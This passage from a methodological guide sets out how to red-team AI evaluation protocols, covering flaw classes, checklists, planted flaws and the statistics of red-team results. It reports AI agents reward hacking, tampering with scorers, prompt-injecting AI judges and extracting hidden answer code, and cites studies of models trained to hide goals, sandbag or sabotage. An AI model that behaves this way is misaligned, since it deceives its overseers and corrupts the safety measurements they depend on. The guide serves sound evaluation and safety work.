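Ahmad and colleagues recommend that a hypothesis for red-teaming a model cover the risk, who would cause it and who would suffer from it. For a protocol, the hypothesis should cover which result would be wrong, in which direction, and whose action would make it wrong.

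The attacker entry can combine the strengths of source-aware and blind teams. Wang and colleagues' program BenchJack reads a benchmark's code to find flaws, but the attack it builds must start the evaluation in the official way and use only information and actions available to a tested model. A source-aware team that follows this rule can search faster than a blind team and still show that the break was possible for a model. The team won't learn how likely a model is to find the flaw unaided.

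*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, has rules for recognising cheating that also suit a success test. Its auditors count an exploit attempt only when the agent carries out an action and the commands themselves make its purpose clear. The agent's stated reasoning can support a finding but is never necessary, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. Attempts count even if the agent later reversed them or a safeguard blocked them. AI reviewers read every trial, and the auditors checked each counted finding by hand and listed 11 borderline cases separately. A red team should likewise base its success test on what a submission did and what mark it received. Listing doubtful cases separately would let the adjudicators see what the red team left out of its count.

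A red team testing a scorer needs a comparison run on work that deserves to pass. Without one, it may mistake a scorer that rejects everything for a good one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats red-teaming as a form of measurement, warns that a model can likewise look robust because it refuses every sensitive question, including legitimate ones. A test of a model's robustness therefore needs harmless questions too.

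### The eight flaw classes

Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted their causes into eight classes. The table illustrates each class with a school exam.

| Flaw class | What is wrong with the evaluation | The same flaw in a school exam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment | Pupils sit the exam in the room where the examiner keeps the mark book |
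| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | The answer sheet is stapled to the question paper |
| Remote code execution into the evaluator | The scorer runs text from the agent as code | The marking machine obeys commands written in the answer box |
| Prompt injection of an AI judge | The judge treats the agent's answer as instructions | An essay asks for full marks, and the examiner obliges |
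| Weak string matching | The scorer looks for a fragment of text instead of a correct answer | A pupil lists every year of the century and gets the mark for the date |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scorer checks something easier than the task | The examiner gives a pass to any paper with a name on it |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer accepts evidence that the agent could have altered | Pupils report their own marks |
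| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not need | Every pupil gets a key to the whole school |

Some flaws matter mainly in combination. An answer on a public website does no harm unless the agent has internet access, and internet access may not help it cheat if nothing useful is online. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark alone, so Wang and colleagues rate them by what else they make possible. A red team that has tested each flaw separately should therefore write a few cards that test pairs of flaws.

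### The Agent-Eval Checklist

Wang and colleagues also turned the eight classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for people who design benchmarks.

| Category | Questions | What a reviewer confirms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | 6 | Scoring code runs outside the agent's environment. Answers and marking criteria are not among the agent's files. Scoring files are read-only. Staff copy submissions out before inspecting them. A check detects altered scoring scripts. If the agent and scorer must share a machine, its permissions keep them apart. |
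| Input handling | 4 | The scorer never runs the agent's text as code. It uses proper parsers for structured data. Any unavoidable execution happens in a restricted space. The scorer checks that each submission has the expected format. |
| AI judge | 5 | Markers separate the agent's text from the judge's instructions. Software removes or neutralises text that resembles an instruction. The judge replies in a fixed format. It marks specific claims or actions instead of whole transcripts. Rule-based checks back it up where possible. |
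| Scoring | 5 | Short answers need an exact or nearly exact match. Staff have tried wrong answers that might match after the scorer tidies the text. Crashed tasks stay in the total. The scorer copes with commas, currency symbols and units. Its own tests include hostile examples. |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | Every category of task goes through full scoring. The scorer really uses the checks in its code. An agent that submits empty responses scores zero on every task. |
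| Permissions | 5 | The agent has only the powers it needs. It cannot reach the controls of the host machine. Internet access covers only necessary addresses. Host folders are read-only where possible. Staff review permissions task by task. |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | Somebody has read the scoring code as an attacker would. A red team has attacked the whole process, from set-up to scoring. |

Small technical points on this list can reverse a decision. Suppose the institute applied its threshold as a percentage, 40%, and an agent solved 76 of 200 tasks while 20 others crashed. The agent would score 38% if the crashed tasks were counted, but 42% if they were dropped, which would put it over the threshold.

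A builder's "yes" is a claim about their own work, so the red team should ask for a file, log or test run as evidence, and then attack a few of the "yes" answers anyway. Each "no" can become the hypothesis on a card.

The checklist covers falsely high scores well because the eight classes come from cases of reward hacking. It has no question about whether testers brought out the model's full ability, whether the tasks represent the danger, or when the sponsor chose the threshold. The question about crashed tasks partly covers selective reporting, but no question covers whole runs that staff leave out. Each of these problems needs its own scenario.

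### A competing elicitation team

To test for weak elicitation, the sponsor can give a second team the same model and ask that team to get a higher score. Both teams must have the same preparation time, computing per task and attempts per task, because otherwise the second team might score higher only by using more of them.

The competing team writes its own prompts and chooses its own tools before it sees the original ones, so that it doesn't inherit the first team's assumptions. It practises on separate tasks, then freezes its set-up and runs it on the real ones. If it adjusted the set-up after each real run, the result might suit only those 200 tasks. A specialist also has to read the new passes, since some could come from reward hacking, in which case the team would have replaced an underestimate with an overestimate.

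Two comparisons help to explain any gain. Rerunning the original set-up shows how much the score varies by chance. The second comparison gives the original team the same extra preparation time as its competitor. If both teams improve equally, the first test probably involved too little effort, but if only the competitor improves, its methods were better.

The way testers package a tool can matter as much as the tool itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator look for hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into other models. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and adding a tool that let the target continue raw text brought no improvement. It succeeded in 58.0% of runs when a helper model wrote varied prompts for the same tool and returned all the results together. A protocol that used the plain tool would have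 badly underestimated what the investigator could do.

The comparison also shows why a budget has to cover everything. The investigator had a limit of 25,000 tokens, but its tools' output did not count, so part of the gain came with extra computing by the helper. The institute should count such computing against the competing team's budget. If the team still fails to raise the score, the result is evidence only about that team with that budget, and a better-funded attacker may do more.

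### Unrepresentative tasks, selected runs and late thresholds

An agent's total can depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Suppose 150 of the institute's tasks involve finding software flaws and 50 involve using them, and that the agent solves 20% of the first group and 90% of the second. It passes 30 + 45 = 75 tasks, which is below the threshold. With 100 tasks of each kind, it would pass 110.

In a scenario for this problem, two experts who haven't seen the tasks list the kinds of work the claim covers and weight each one. Others then sort the 200 tasks into those kinds and recalculate the score. The attack succeeds if a defensible weighting reverses the recommendation. A second pair of experts does the same independently, and if the two pairs disagree widely, the claim is too vague to test. The experts should also read the tasks afterwards. Stanford AIMS Lab cites a finding by Chouldechova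 and colleagues (2026) that some prompts in tests of harmful behaviour are innocent, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without doing anything unsafe.

Testing for selective reporting requires a different attacker, because it happens after the runs have finished. The red team's insider plays a developer who makes five full runs and submits the most convenient one. If each run has a 30% chance of scoring below 80, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) that at least one of the five will. The attack succeeds if the institute's reviewers accept the chosen run as the complete record. In the comparison case, the reviewers receive all five runs, honestly labelled, which they should accept. If the attack succeeds, the institute can require developers to register each run before it starts.

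Some published attack results are hard to compare because they count success over different numbers of attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each harmful request, without any special attack, and got at least one success for 83% of requests on one older model. Every card should therefore state whether the team counts the first attempt or the best of several.

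To test whether a protocol lets analysts choose thresholds after seeing the results, the red team can hide the decision rule and give two analysts the same 200 marks, asking one to justify extra safeguards and the other to justify doing without them. Suppose the marks include 70 clear passes and 12 disputed ones. An analyst could report 82 passes by counting the disputed attempts, or 70 by leaving them out. If independent reviewers find both reports acceptable, the written rule leaves too much open. A third analyst, who has the complete rule and no assigned conclusion, provides the comparison. The red team can also check for a dated record of the threshold from before the first result.

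The institute would have to widen its charter before using the scenario on task mix or asking why it chose 40% as the threshold.

### Paired answers for AI judges

If the scorer is an AI judge, the red team can give it two answers that differ only in a feature that should not affect the score. Different scores then suggest a flaw in the judge. Length is one feature to test, because a judge in Anthropic's jailbreak exercise gave credit for very long answers.

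Researchers have published several ways to build such pairs:

- For length, *BabelJudge* (2026) adds repeated sentences to an answer. The longer version is worse, so a judge that prefers it is rewarding length.
- For order, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) swaps the positions of two competing answers while leaving the task and marking criteria alone.
- For layout and wording, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, change blank lines, spacing or indentation, or paraphrase the answer.

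Dev and colleagues also rewrite some answers so that the correct verdict changes. A red team needs these pairs too, because without them a judge that gave every answer the same mark would look perfectly stable.

None of the four AI judges tested on four benchmarks was reliable on all of them. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the judges reached the expected verdict for 72% of paraphrased answers, but for only 50% to 62% of answers with a changed layout. But each test used just ten answers, and on another benchmark, FORTRESS, paraphrasing caused more problems than changing the layout.

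A test that alters answers also needs unchanged answers for comparison. On a benchmark of school essays, Dev and colleagues' judges gave the expected score to 35–53% of essays with a changed layout and to 37.5% of exact duplicates. Much of the apparent effect of layout on those essays may therefore be ordinary inconsistency in scoring.

Whether a feature should matter depends on what the judge is marking. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that layout is irrelevant to whether a summary is faithful to its source but can be relevant to whether it is professional. Extra detail should lower a mark for concision and may raise one for coverage. Their system, SANE, uses an AI agent to write tests for a particular judge, and an AI panel then makes three checks: that the planned change suits the criterion, that the new text really contains the change, and that the expected effect on the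 mark applies to this example. The share of cases that pass all three is

0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57.

More than two in five potential cases would therefore have been unfair tests of the judge, mostly because the plan was wrong or the text didn't carry it out. A subject expert on the red team should make the same three checks before anyone attributes a failure to the judge, particularly because Ludwick and Hsiao had no human estimate of how often their panel was wrong.

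*Jagged Judges* (2026) measures the share of items whose verdict changes from a baseline. On a five-point scale, it generally counts only moves of two points or more, which excludes minor drift. A red team should subtract the share of verdicts that change even when the answer stays the same, and count upward and downward moves separately. If padding turns 13 failures into passes and two passes into failures, the flaw mainly produces verdicts that are too high.

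The original answers should come from every model that the protocol compares. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the expected result of an imperfect judge as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate of bad answers, TPR is the share of bad answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 20%, and the judge catches 90% of bad answers from each. If it wrongly flags 5% of one model's good answers and 20% of the other's, perhaps because of their style, the measured rates will be 22% and 34%.

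### Planting flaws

If a red team reports nothing, the sponsor can't tell whether the protocol is sound or the team is weak. One way to find out is to plant known flaws in a copy of the protocol and see which ones the team finds. The next section covers how to estimate the number of missed flaws from the result. The best-documented exercises planted problems in models, but their designs can also be applied to protocols.

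In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a goal and keep it secret, then challenged teams of human researchers who did not know the goal to uncover it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that a person can take on such a challenge only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI investigators, which can start afresh each time. A single investigator solved it in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and a system that pooled the findings of many investigators solved it in 42%. Anthropic had also used the challenge while developing these investigators, so the rates may not carry over to other cases. A sponsor should therefore keep the flaws it uses for practice separate from those it uses for measurement.

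The UK AI Security Institute has run an exercise of this kind on deliberate underperformance, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025).

A later exercise included models without a planted problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Given two hours to read the results and classify the models, one researcher got all five right. The auditor's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the other two in individual transcripts, but the averages obscured that evidence.

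The two harmless models were useful because both behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, so the auditor couldn't simply pick out any model with a flaw. A sponsor can get a similar effect by leaving some awkward but correct code in the copy. The saboteurs in this exercise made no attempt to hide, so success there is weak evidence that an auditor would catch subtler problems.

At the institute, the person who plants the flaws should know the protocol well but should not be a red-team member or an adjudicator. The safety officer needs the list of planted flaws to check that none of them opens a real route to the internet. The red team should know that the copy may contain planted flaws, but not how many. The adjudicators should not know which findings concern planted flaws, because they may judge those findings differently.

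Planted flaws have to be realistic, because how a flaw is planted affects how easily a red team finds it. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, training some on documents that described the behaviour and others on examples of it. With the best tool, an AI investigator found the behaviour in 83% to 87% of runs on the models trained on documents. The tool helped much less on the models trained on examples. A sponsor that planted every flaw the same way could badly misjudge its red team's ability.

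A recent file date or an unfamiliar coding style can give away a planted flaw. The planter can avoid this by restoring a fault that staff once fixed, or by imitating faults that auditors have found in other benchmarks. The source-aware team must not have the protocol's version history, since comparing the copy with an older version would reveal every change. Some flaws, such as a missing tool, should produce falsely low results, and others, such as a report template with no space for discarded runs, should lie outside the code. The planter should confirm that each flaw works, and a colleague should later check that none has reached the live protocol.

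### Three cards for the 200-task case

The first card turns a question from the Agent-Eval Checklist into a scenario. This scenario costs little and doesn't need a model, so the institute should run it early.

| Entry | Card 1: the scorer accepts empty work |
| --- | --- |
| Hypothesis | The script passes at least one task when the submission contains no work. This would cause a false high. |
| Attacker | The source-aware team, imitating a weak agent that gives up. |
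| Access | The task statements and a copy of the script. No model. |
| Budget | Two person-days. Three scoring runs over all 200 tasks: one with blank submissions, one with the starting files unchanged, and one with only a statement that the work is finished. |
| Success test | Any pass that the team can repeat on a clean copy. The team reports the number of affected tasks. |
| Stop condition | All three runs are complete, or the script changes a file or contacts an address outside the copy. |
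| Comparison run | The known working solution for each task. All 200 should pass, and any failure goes on a separate card about false lows. |

The second card continues the example in which the agent first got 70 passes. It allows three runs because a single lucky run could cross the threshold.

| Entry | Card 2: weak elicitation |
| --- | --- |
| Hypothesis | The model can solve at least 80 tasks with a better set-up and the same computing budget. The count of 70 is a false low. |
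| Attacker | A competing elicitation team: the blind team's elicitation specialist and computer-security expert. |
| Access | The model with filters off, its reasoning, and 30 practice tasks that are not among the 200. Fine-tuning if the developer has agreed. |
| Budget | Ten person-days. A fixed amount of computing for practice. In the final runs, one attempt per task and the original limit on computing, including any used by helper models. |
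| Success test | An average of at least 80 passes over three final runs, while the comparison runs average below 80. The judging specialist first removes passes gained by reward hacking. |
| Stop condition | The budget runs out, the set-up turns out to contain answers to particular tasks, or the agent tries to leave the test environment. |
| Comparison run | Three new runs of the original set-up under the same limits. |

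The third card depends on markers, which are unique, meaningless strings of text. Before the run, the institute adds one to every file that contains a reference answer. An agent could not produce such a string by working on the task honestly, so its presence in a transcript shows that the agent reached the file.

| Entry | Card 3: an answer leak |
| --- | --- |
| Hypothesis | An agent can reach the reference answer to at least one task during the test. This would cause a false high. |
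| Attacker | The blind team, with a weak agent that wants a high score. |
| Access | Only what a tested agent would see. The safety officer keeps the list of markers. |
| Budget | Three person-days and one run over all 200 tasks. |
| Success test | A marker appears in a transcript or submission, or the logs show that the agent opened a file containing an answer. An answer that the agent reached but did not use still counts. |
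| Stop condition | The run is complete, or the agent contacts an unlisted address or uses a login that the institute did not issue. |
| Comparison run | The same agent on a copy with all the reference answers removed. A lower score there suggests how many passes came from the leak. |

Markers can't detect answers that the model saw in training, so the institute needs a further card that compares scores on the original tasks with scores on newly written versions of equal difficulty.

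### Open exploration and fixed scripts

Scenario cards direct the red team towards flaws that somebody has already imagined. Open exploration can find others, but the sponsor won't know how much of the protocol the team covered. Ahmad and colleagues describe a similar choice in OpenAI's red-teaming of models. OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks, while for more structured tests it may specify the subjects, the type of attacker and the format of the findings.

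Stanford AIMS Lab compares 50 people who each spend an hour on many kinds of attack with five experts who each spend ten hours on one kind. Both plans take 50 person-hours, but the larger group covers more kinds of attack, while the experts produce harder ones. The chapter addresses this trade-off with a written specification that sets the categories, the minimum number of tests in each, their difficulty and the marking rules. A sponsor can use its set of cards as this specification and check that every part of the protocol has at least one card.

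AuditBench provides some evidence that fixed starting instructions and exploratory chat reveal different things. The AI investigator did slightly worse overall when it could read summaries of conversations generated from 106 fixed starting instructions than when it explored by chat alone (30.9% against 35.5%). But with the summaries, it recognised one hidden behaviour, excessive deference to users, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 by chat alone. For another, concerning animal welfare, it succeeded in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 by chat alone.

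The institute has 105 person-days. A reasonable split would be 45 for cards and the checklist, 40 for open exploration, and 20 in reserve for reproducing breaks and following up leads. The blind team should explore for a week before it sees any cards, because a list of suspected flaws may narrow what it looks for. The source-aware team can start with the checklist, which is a quick way to check for common faults.

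During open exploration, people should work separately at first and pool their findings later. Anthropic ran many AI investigators in parallel because a single one often fixated on an early hypothesis, and human teams can make the same mistake. Part of the reserve should pay for someone to read individual transcripts, since a summary alone did not expose two of the three saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' exercise.

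After the exercise, the institute can count how many accepted breaks came from cards and how many from exploration, and use the counts to adjust the next split. Any break that no card covered should get its own card, so that the next team can test for it in a day or two.

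## Working out what the results show

When a red team finishes, the sponsor has a list of reported breaks and a record of failed attacks. Some reported breaks will turn out to be mistaken or unimportant. The failed attacks are harder to interpret, since an attack can fail because the protocol is sound or because the attackers were weak.

### Triage

The adjudicators can sort reported breaks by asking whether someone can repeat the break, whether the solution was illegitimate, how many tasks the flaw affects, and whether the flaw changes the decision.

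Someone other than the finder should repeat the attack on a clean copy, using only the written report. If the scorer is a script, one or two repeats are usually enough. An AI judge may mark the same answer differently each time, so the adjudicators might need ten repeats and should record how many succeed. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which describes an automated red team for models, includes this reproducibility rate among its six measures. In its method, experts also check a sample of the findings to estimate how many are false. A sponsor should do the same if its red team's automated tools report more findings than people can read.

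METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, so a surprising solution that the task permits is a success rather than a hack. The audit in *OWE-Bench* likewise lets agents reuse public methods and code. If two careful readers disagree about whether a task statement permits a method, the statement is ambiguous, and the adjudicators should record that instead of a hack.

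A flaw in a benchmark may expose a single task or all of them. Wang and colleagues attribute their near-perfect scores to faults in the benchmarks' overall design, which exposed almost every task. AgentBench, the only benchmark where the attack scored below 90%, has more varied tasks, and the attack worked on every task in one of its subsets.

The number of tasks a model could pass by hacking can be much larger than the number it does pass that way. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four agent benchmarks used to test the two Laguna models were open to hacking, through leaked project history or web searches for the answers. The developers removed the history from their copies and built an AI judge to detect these strategies. They ran the judge on all their evaluation runs, added a manual review, and found no significant reward hacking. Their scores may therefore be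 sound despite the flaws in the official benchmarks, although a judge built to catch known strategies can miss new ones.

The answers give each break a severity. These levels are a suggestion for the institute's 200 tasks.

| Severity | What the adjudicators have shown | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | The break reverses the current recommendation, or an agent acted outside the test environment | 24 of an agent's 92 passes are hacks |
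| High | The break leaves this recommendation standing but could reverse the next one | The script passes empty work on 50 tasks, but no tested agent has submitted any |
| Moderate | The break changes the score, but only a count very close to 80 would be affected | The script rejects a correct answer to one task |
| Low | The break changes no marks | The report gives the wrong date for a run |

### Two corrections that reverse the recommendation

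Suppose an agent passed 92 of the 200 tasks, or 46%, and the institute recommended extra safeguards. The adjudicators then find that 24 of those passes were hacks. If the institute counts them as failures, the agent has 68 passes, or 34%. That is below the 40% threshold, so the institute reverses its recommendation. Thirteen hacks would have been enough to reverse it, because they would have left 79 passes, or 39.5%.

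Reading only a sample of the passes might not have settled the matter. If the adjudicators had read 20 passes at random and found five hacks, their best estimate would have been 23 hacks in total. But at 95% confidence, there could have been as few as ten, too few to change the recommendation. With only 92 passes, it is practical to read them all.

In the opposite error, an agent passes 70 tasks, or 35%, and the institute recommends no extra safeguards. A competing elicitation team, using the same model and limits, then gets the agent to pass 14 more. That brings the total to 84, or 42%, and the institute now recommends extra safeguards.

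The 14 has to be a net gain. If the new set-up solved 14 further tasks but failed six that the old one had solved, its score would be only 78. Combining the two lists of solved tasks would bring the score back to 84, but the agent would then have had two attempts at every task when the protocol allows one.

Both corrected scores are close enough to the threshold that chance could have decided which side they fell on. If the 200 tasks are a sample from a larger set of similar tasks, 68 passes are compatible with a true pass rate of about 27% to 41%, and 84 passes are compatible with a rate of about 35% to 49%. The institute can still apply its rule, because the rule concerns only these 200 tasks, but its report should give these ranges.

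Counting every hack as a failure can also replace a score that is too high with one that is too low, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task without it. If the agent could have solved 12 of the 24 hacked tasks, the true count would be 80 and the original recommendation would have been right. The adjudicators can check this by closing the shortcut in the copy and running the agent again on those 24 tasks.

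### Three estimates from the same runs

METR faced a larger version of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Applying the same three treatments to the institute's 92 passes shows how the choice of treatment would affect a decision that depends on a threshold.

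| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval | Result in the 200-task case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 68 of 200 (34%) |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 68 of 176 (39%) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Estimate lies far outside the reliable range | 92 of 200 (46%) |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

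Discarding the disputed attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which assumes that the model couldn't have done those tasks without cheating. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so a different set-up might have produced a different estimate for the same model.

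METR still judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement is reasonable, but it did not come from the time-horizon test, and part of the evidence came from the developer. A sponsor in the same position should publish all three results and identify the outside evidence behind its decision.

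### A published audit of exploit attempts

The cheating in *OWE-Bench* had almost no effect on the results. Fourteen models attempted each of 26 long engineering tasks eight times, and 38 of the 2,912 trials (1.3%) contained an exploit attempt. In the ten least clear-cut cases, agents copied shapes from public worked examples instead of writing a program to convert new drawings. Excluding these leaves 28 trials, or 1.0%.

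Only eight attempts earned a score above zero. The benchmark's builders set those eight scores to zero. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 points, and the rankings didn't change. Some agents tried to tamper with the scorer, but none gained by it, because the scorer runs separately with its own clean copy of the checking code.

The builders manually check each counted finding, which removes false alarms but does not reveal exploit attempts that the AI reviewers missed. A sponsor could measure how many its reviewers miss by putting known attempts among the transcripts.

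The 1.3% also describes ordinary runs, in which nobody had asked the agents to cheat. The audit excludes trials from task development, when the *OWE-Bench* team told agents to maximise their scores without doing the work and gave some of them the scorer's code. Wang and colleagues' attack program, by contrast, searched for exploits, so its near-perfect scores show what was possible on other benchmarks. A sponsor needs attacks to find out whether a protocol can fail, as well as an audit of real runs to find out whether it did.

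### What finding nothing supports

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made no counted exploit attempts in its 208 trials. *OWE-Bench* cautions that this doesn't prove the model never cheats. A simple calculation gives an upper limit on how often it might cheat.

Suppose that attempts are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability p. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is (1 − p)^100. It equals 5% when

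p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

If no attempt in 100 succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3%, because a higher rate would produce 100 straight failures less than 5% of the time. For n attempts without a success, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For DeepSeek's 208 trials it would be about 1.4%.

Those trials were not really independent, since eight of them concerned each task. An agent that takes a shortcut once may well take it again, and seven of the 11 exploit attempts by another model, Gemini 4 Argon, were on one task. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by

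1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With eight trials per task and an invented correlation of 0.1, DeepSeek's 208 trials are worth about 122 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 2.4%. Kaur treats this as an approximation. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none that reported how strongly the trials depended on one another.

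An adaptive attacker violates the assumptions more seriously, because each attempt draws on what the attacker learned from earlier failures. The attempts are therefore not independent, and the chance of success changes from one to the next. For this reason, Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. A second trial starts again with a different person and no shared notes. After one failed campaign, the success rate for campaigns of that kind could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. Five failed campaigns lower this upper bound to about 45%, and ten to about 26%.

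The bound also covers only attacks similar to those the team tried. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models with adaptive attacks and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the make-up of a red team, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can change what it finds. A sponsor that reports a failed attack should therefore describe the attackers, their access and their budget alongside the bound.

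### Estimating how many flaws the red team missed

Planted flaws directly measure a red team's ability. If a team finds eight out of ten, the obvious estimate of its detection rate is 80%. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, which Beyer and colleagues use for attack success rates, runs from about 44% to 97%. If the team's true rate were at the lower end, it would find eight or more of the ten only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end it would find eight or fewer equally rarely. Doubling the number of planted flaws still leaves a wide range, from about 56% to 94% if the team finds 16 of 20.

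If the same team also found 15 genuine flaws, a detection rate of 80% would mean the protocol had about 19 genuine flaws in all. Across the interval for the detection rate, the total could be from 15 to 34. Even this range assumes that the planted flaws were as hard to find as the real ones.

A sponsor can also estimate the total number of flaws by comparing the lists of two teams that worked independently. Biologists use the same method to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then see how many animals in the next catch are marked. Suppose Team A finds 12 flaws and Team B finds nine, with six on both lists. Team A found six of Team B's nine, which suggests that it finds about two-thirds of all flaws. The total would then be about 18.

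Chapman's formula adjusts this reasoning for small numbers. If n1 and n2 are the numbers found by each team and m is the number they share, the estimated total is

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = (13 × 10)/7 − 1 ≈ 17.6.

The teams found 12 + 9 − 6 = 15 different flaws between them, so an estimated total of about 18 leaves about three still to find. The standard error is about 2.4, so a total of 22 would not be surprising. The estimate also depends heavily on the overlap. If the adjudicators decided that two of the six shared findings were really different flaws, m would fall to four and the estimated total would rise to 25.

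The formula assumes that Team B is no more likely to find a flaw if Team A has found it. In practice, easy flaws tend to appear on both lists and hard ones on neither. Suppose a protocol has 10 easy flaws, which each team finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each team finds 10% of the time. On average, each team will find 9 + 2 = 11 flaws, and 8.1 + 0.2 = 8.3 flaws will be on both lists. Chapman's formula then gives about 14, less than half of the true 30. The large overlap makes the search look almost complete, although the teams have found few of the hard flaws.

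This bias is likely in real exercises. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming language models, notes that people given open-ended instructions may focus on familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that rewards for finding obvious harms can strengthen this tendency. Two teams that run the same automated tool will also share findings for that reason alone. The sponsor should treat Chapman's estimate as closer to a minimum than a best guess.

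Comparing teams with different access can cause the opposite error. The institute's blind team will rarely find a fault buried in the script, and its source-aware team may pay little attention to the agent's environment. Their lists would overlap very little even if both teams were thorough, so the formula would give too high a total. The institute would need a second blind or source-aware team to make a fair comparison. Neither planting flaws nor comparing teams can count a kind of flaw that nobody involved would recognise.

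### The evidential ceiling

Kaur asks how far a test result should change somebody's mind. The analysis compares two hypotheses about a model: that it causes harm at a rate p, which is too high, or at a lower, acceptable rate rp, where r is less than 1. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the likelihood ratio is

Λ0 = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

The new odds of the higher rate are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio Λ0. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth. The evidential ceiling is the most that one result can change the odds within a given testing budget. This table shows how many prompts a clean result must cover when the acceptable rate is half the higher one.

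| Effect on the odds of the higher rate | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold cut | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Tenfold cut | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Hundredfold cut | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, enough to provide a tenfold cut for a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts but not for one that occurs once in 1,000. Kaur concludes that critics are wrong to call safety benchmarks nearly worthless, but that developers should not rely on them for rare catastrophic harms, which require other kinds of evidence.

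How large a cut the sponsor should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds that the model is dangerous are O0, the clean result must bring Λ0 down to 1/(L × O0). With L = 100 and even prior odds, the sponsor needs the hundredfold cut.

A clean result can be stronger evidence about a model's harm rate than a failure. With 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful answers, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three. A single harmful answer is fewer than either, so it favours the lower rate by nearly seven to one, while a clean result favours it by almost 14 to one. However, one reproduced failure does prove that the model can cause the harm, though not how often it does so. For a protocol, whether a failure can happen is often what matters, because one reproduced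 break shows that a scorer can accept wrong work.

Kaur extends the analysis to adaptive red teams by replacing harm rates with the chances that a campaign succeeds. Here q1 is the probability that a red team reports a serious flaw when the protocol has one, and q0 is the probability that it reports one when the protocol has none. A clean campaign, meaning one that reports no serious flaw, multiplies the odds that the protocol has one by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). In Kaur's invented example, q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, so one clean campaign divides the odds by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. If q1 and q0 are both 0.9, a clean campaign provides no evidence, because the red team is equally likely to report a serious flaw whether or not one exists.

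The mathematics is sound and, as Kaur acknowledges, old and simple, but the inputs are hard to measure. Measuring the detection rate, q1, requires a positive control, a case in which the tester knows the problem is present. For a protocol, planted flaws can be the positive controls. If the institute's team found eight of ten planted flaws and q0 is 0.1, a clean campaign cuts the odds of a serious flaw by a factor of 4.5. Because the detection rate is uncertain, the factor could be as low as 1.6 or higher than 30.

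Combining several campaigns is riskier still. With Kaur's example rates, five clean campaigns would cut the odds of a serious flaw by a factor of 9^5, or about 59,000. But if none of the available teams can find one serious flaw in five, the odds can fall no more than fivefold, however many campaigns come back clean. Kaur requires campaigns to be independent, but campaigns run by teams with the same training and tools are not.

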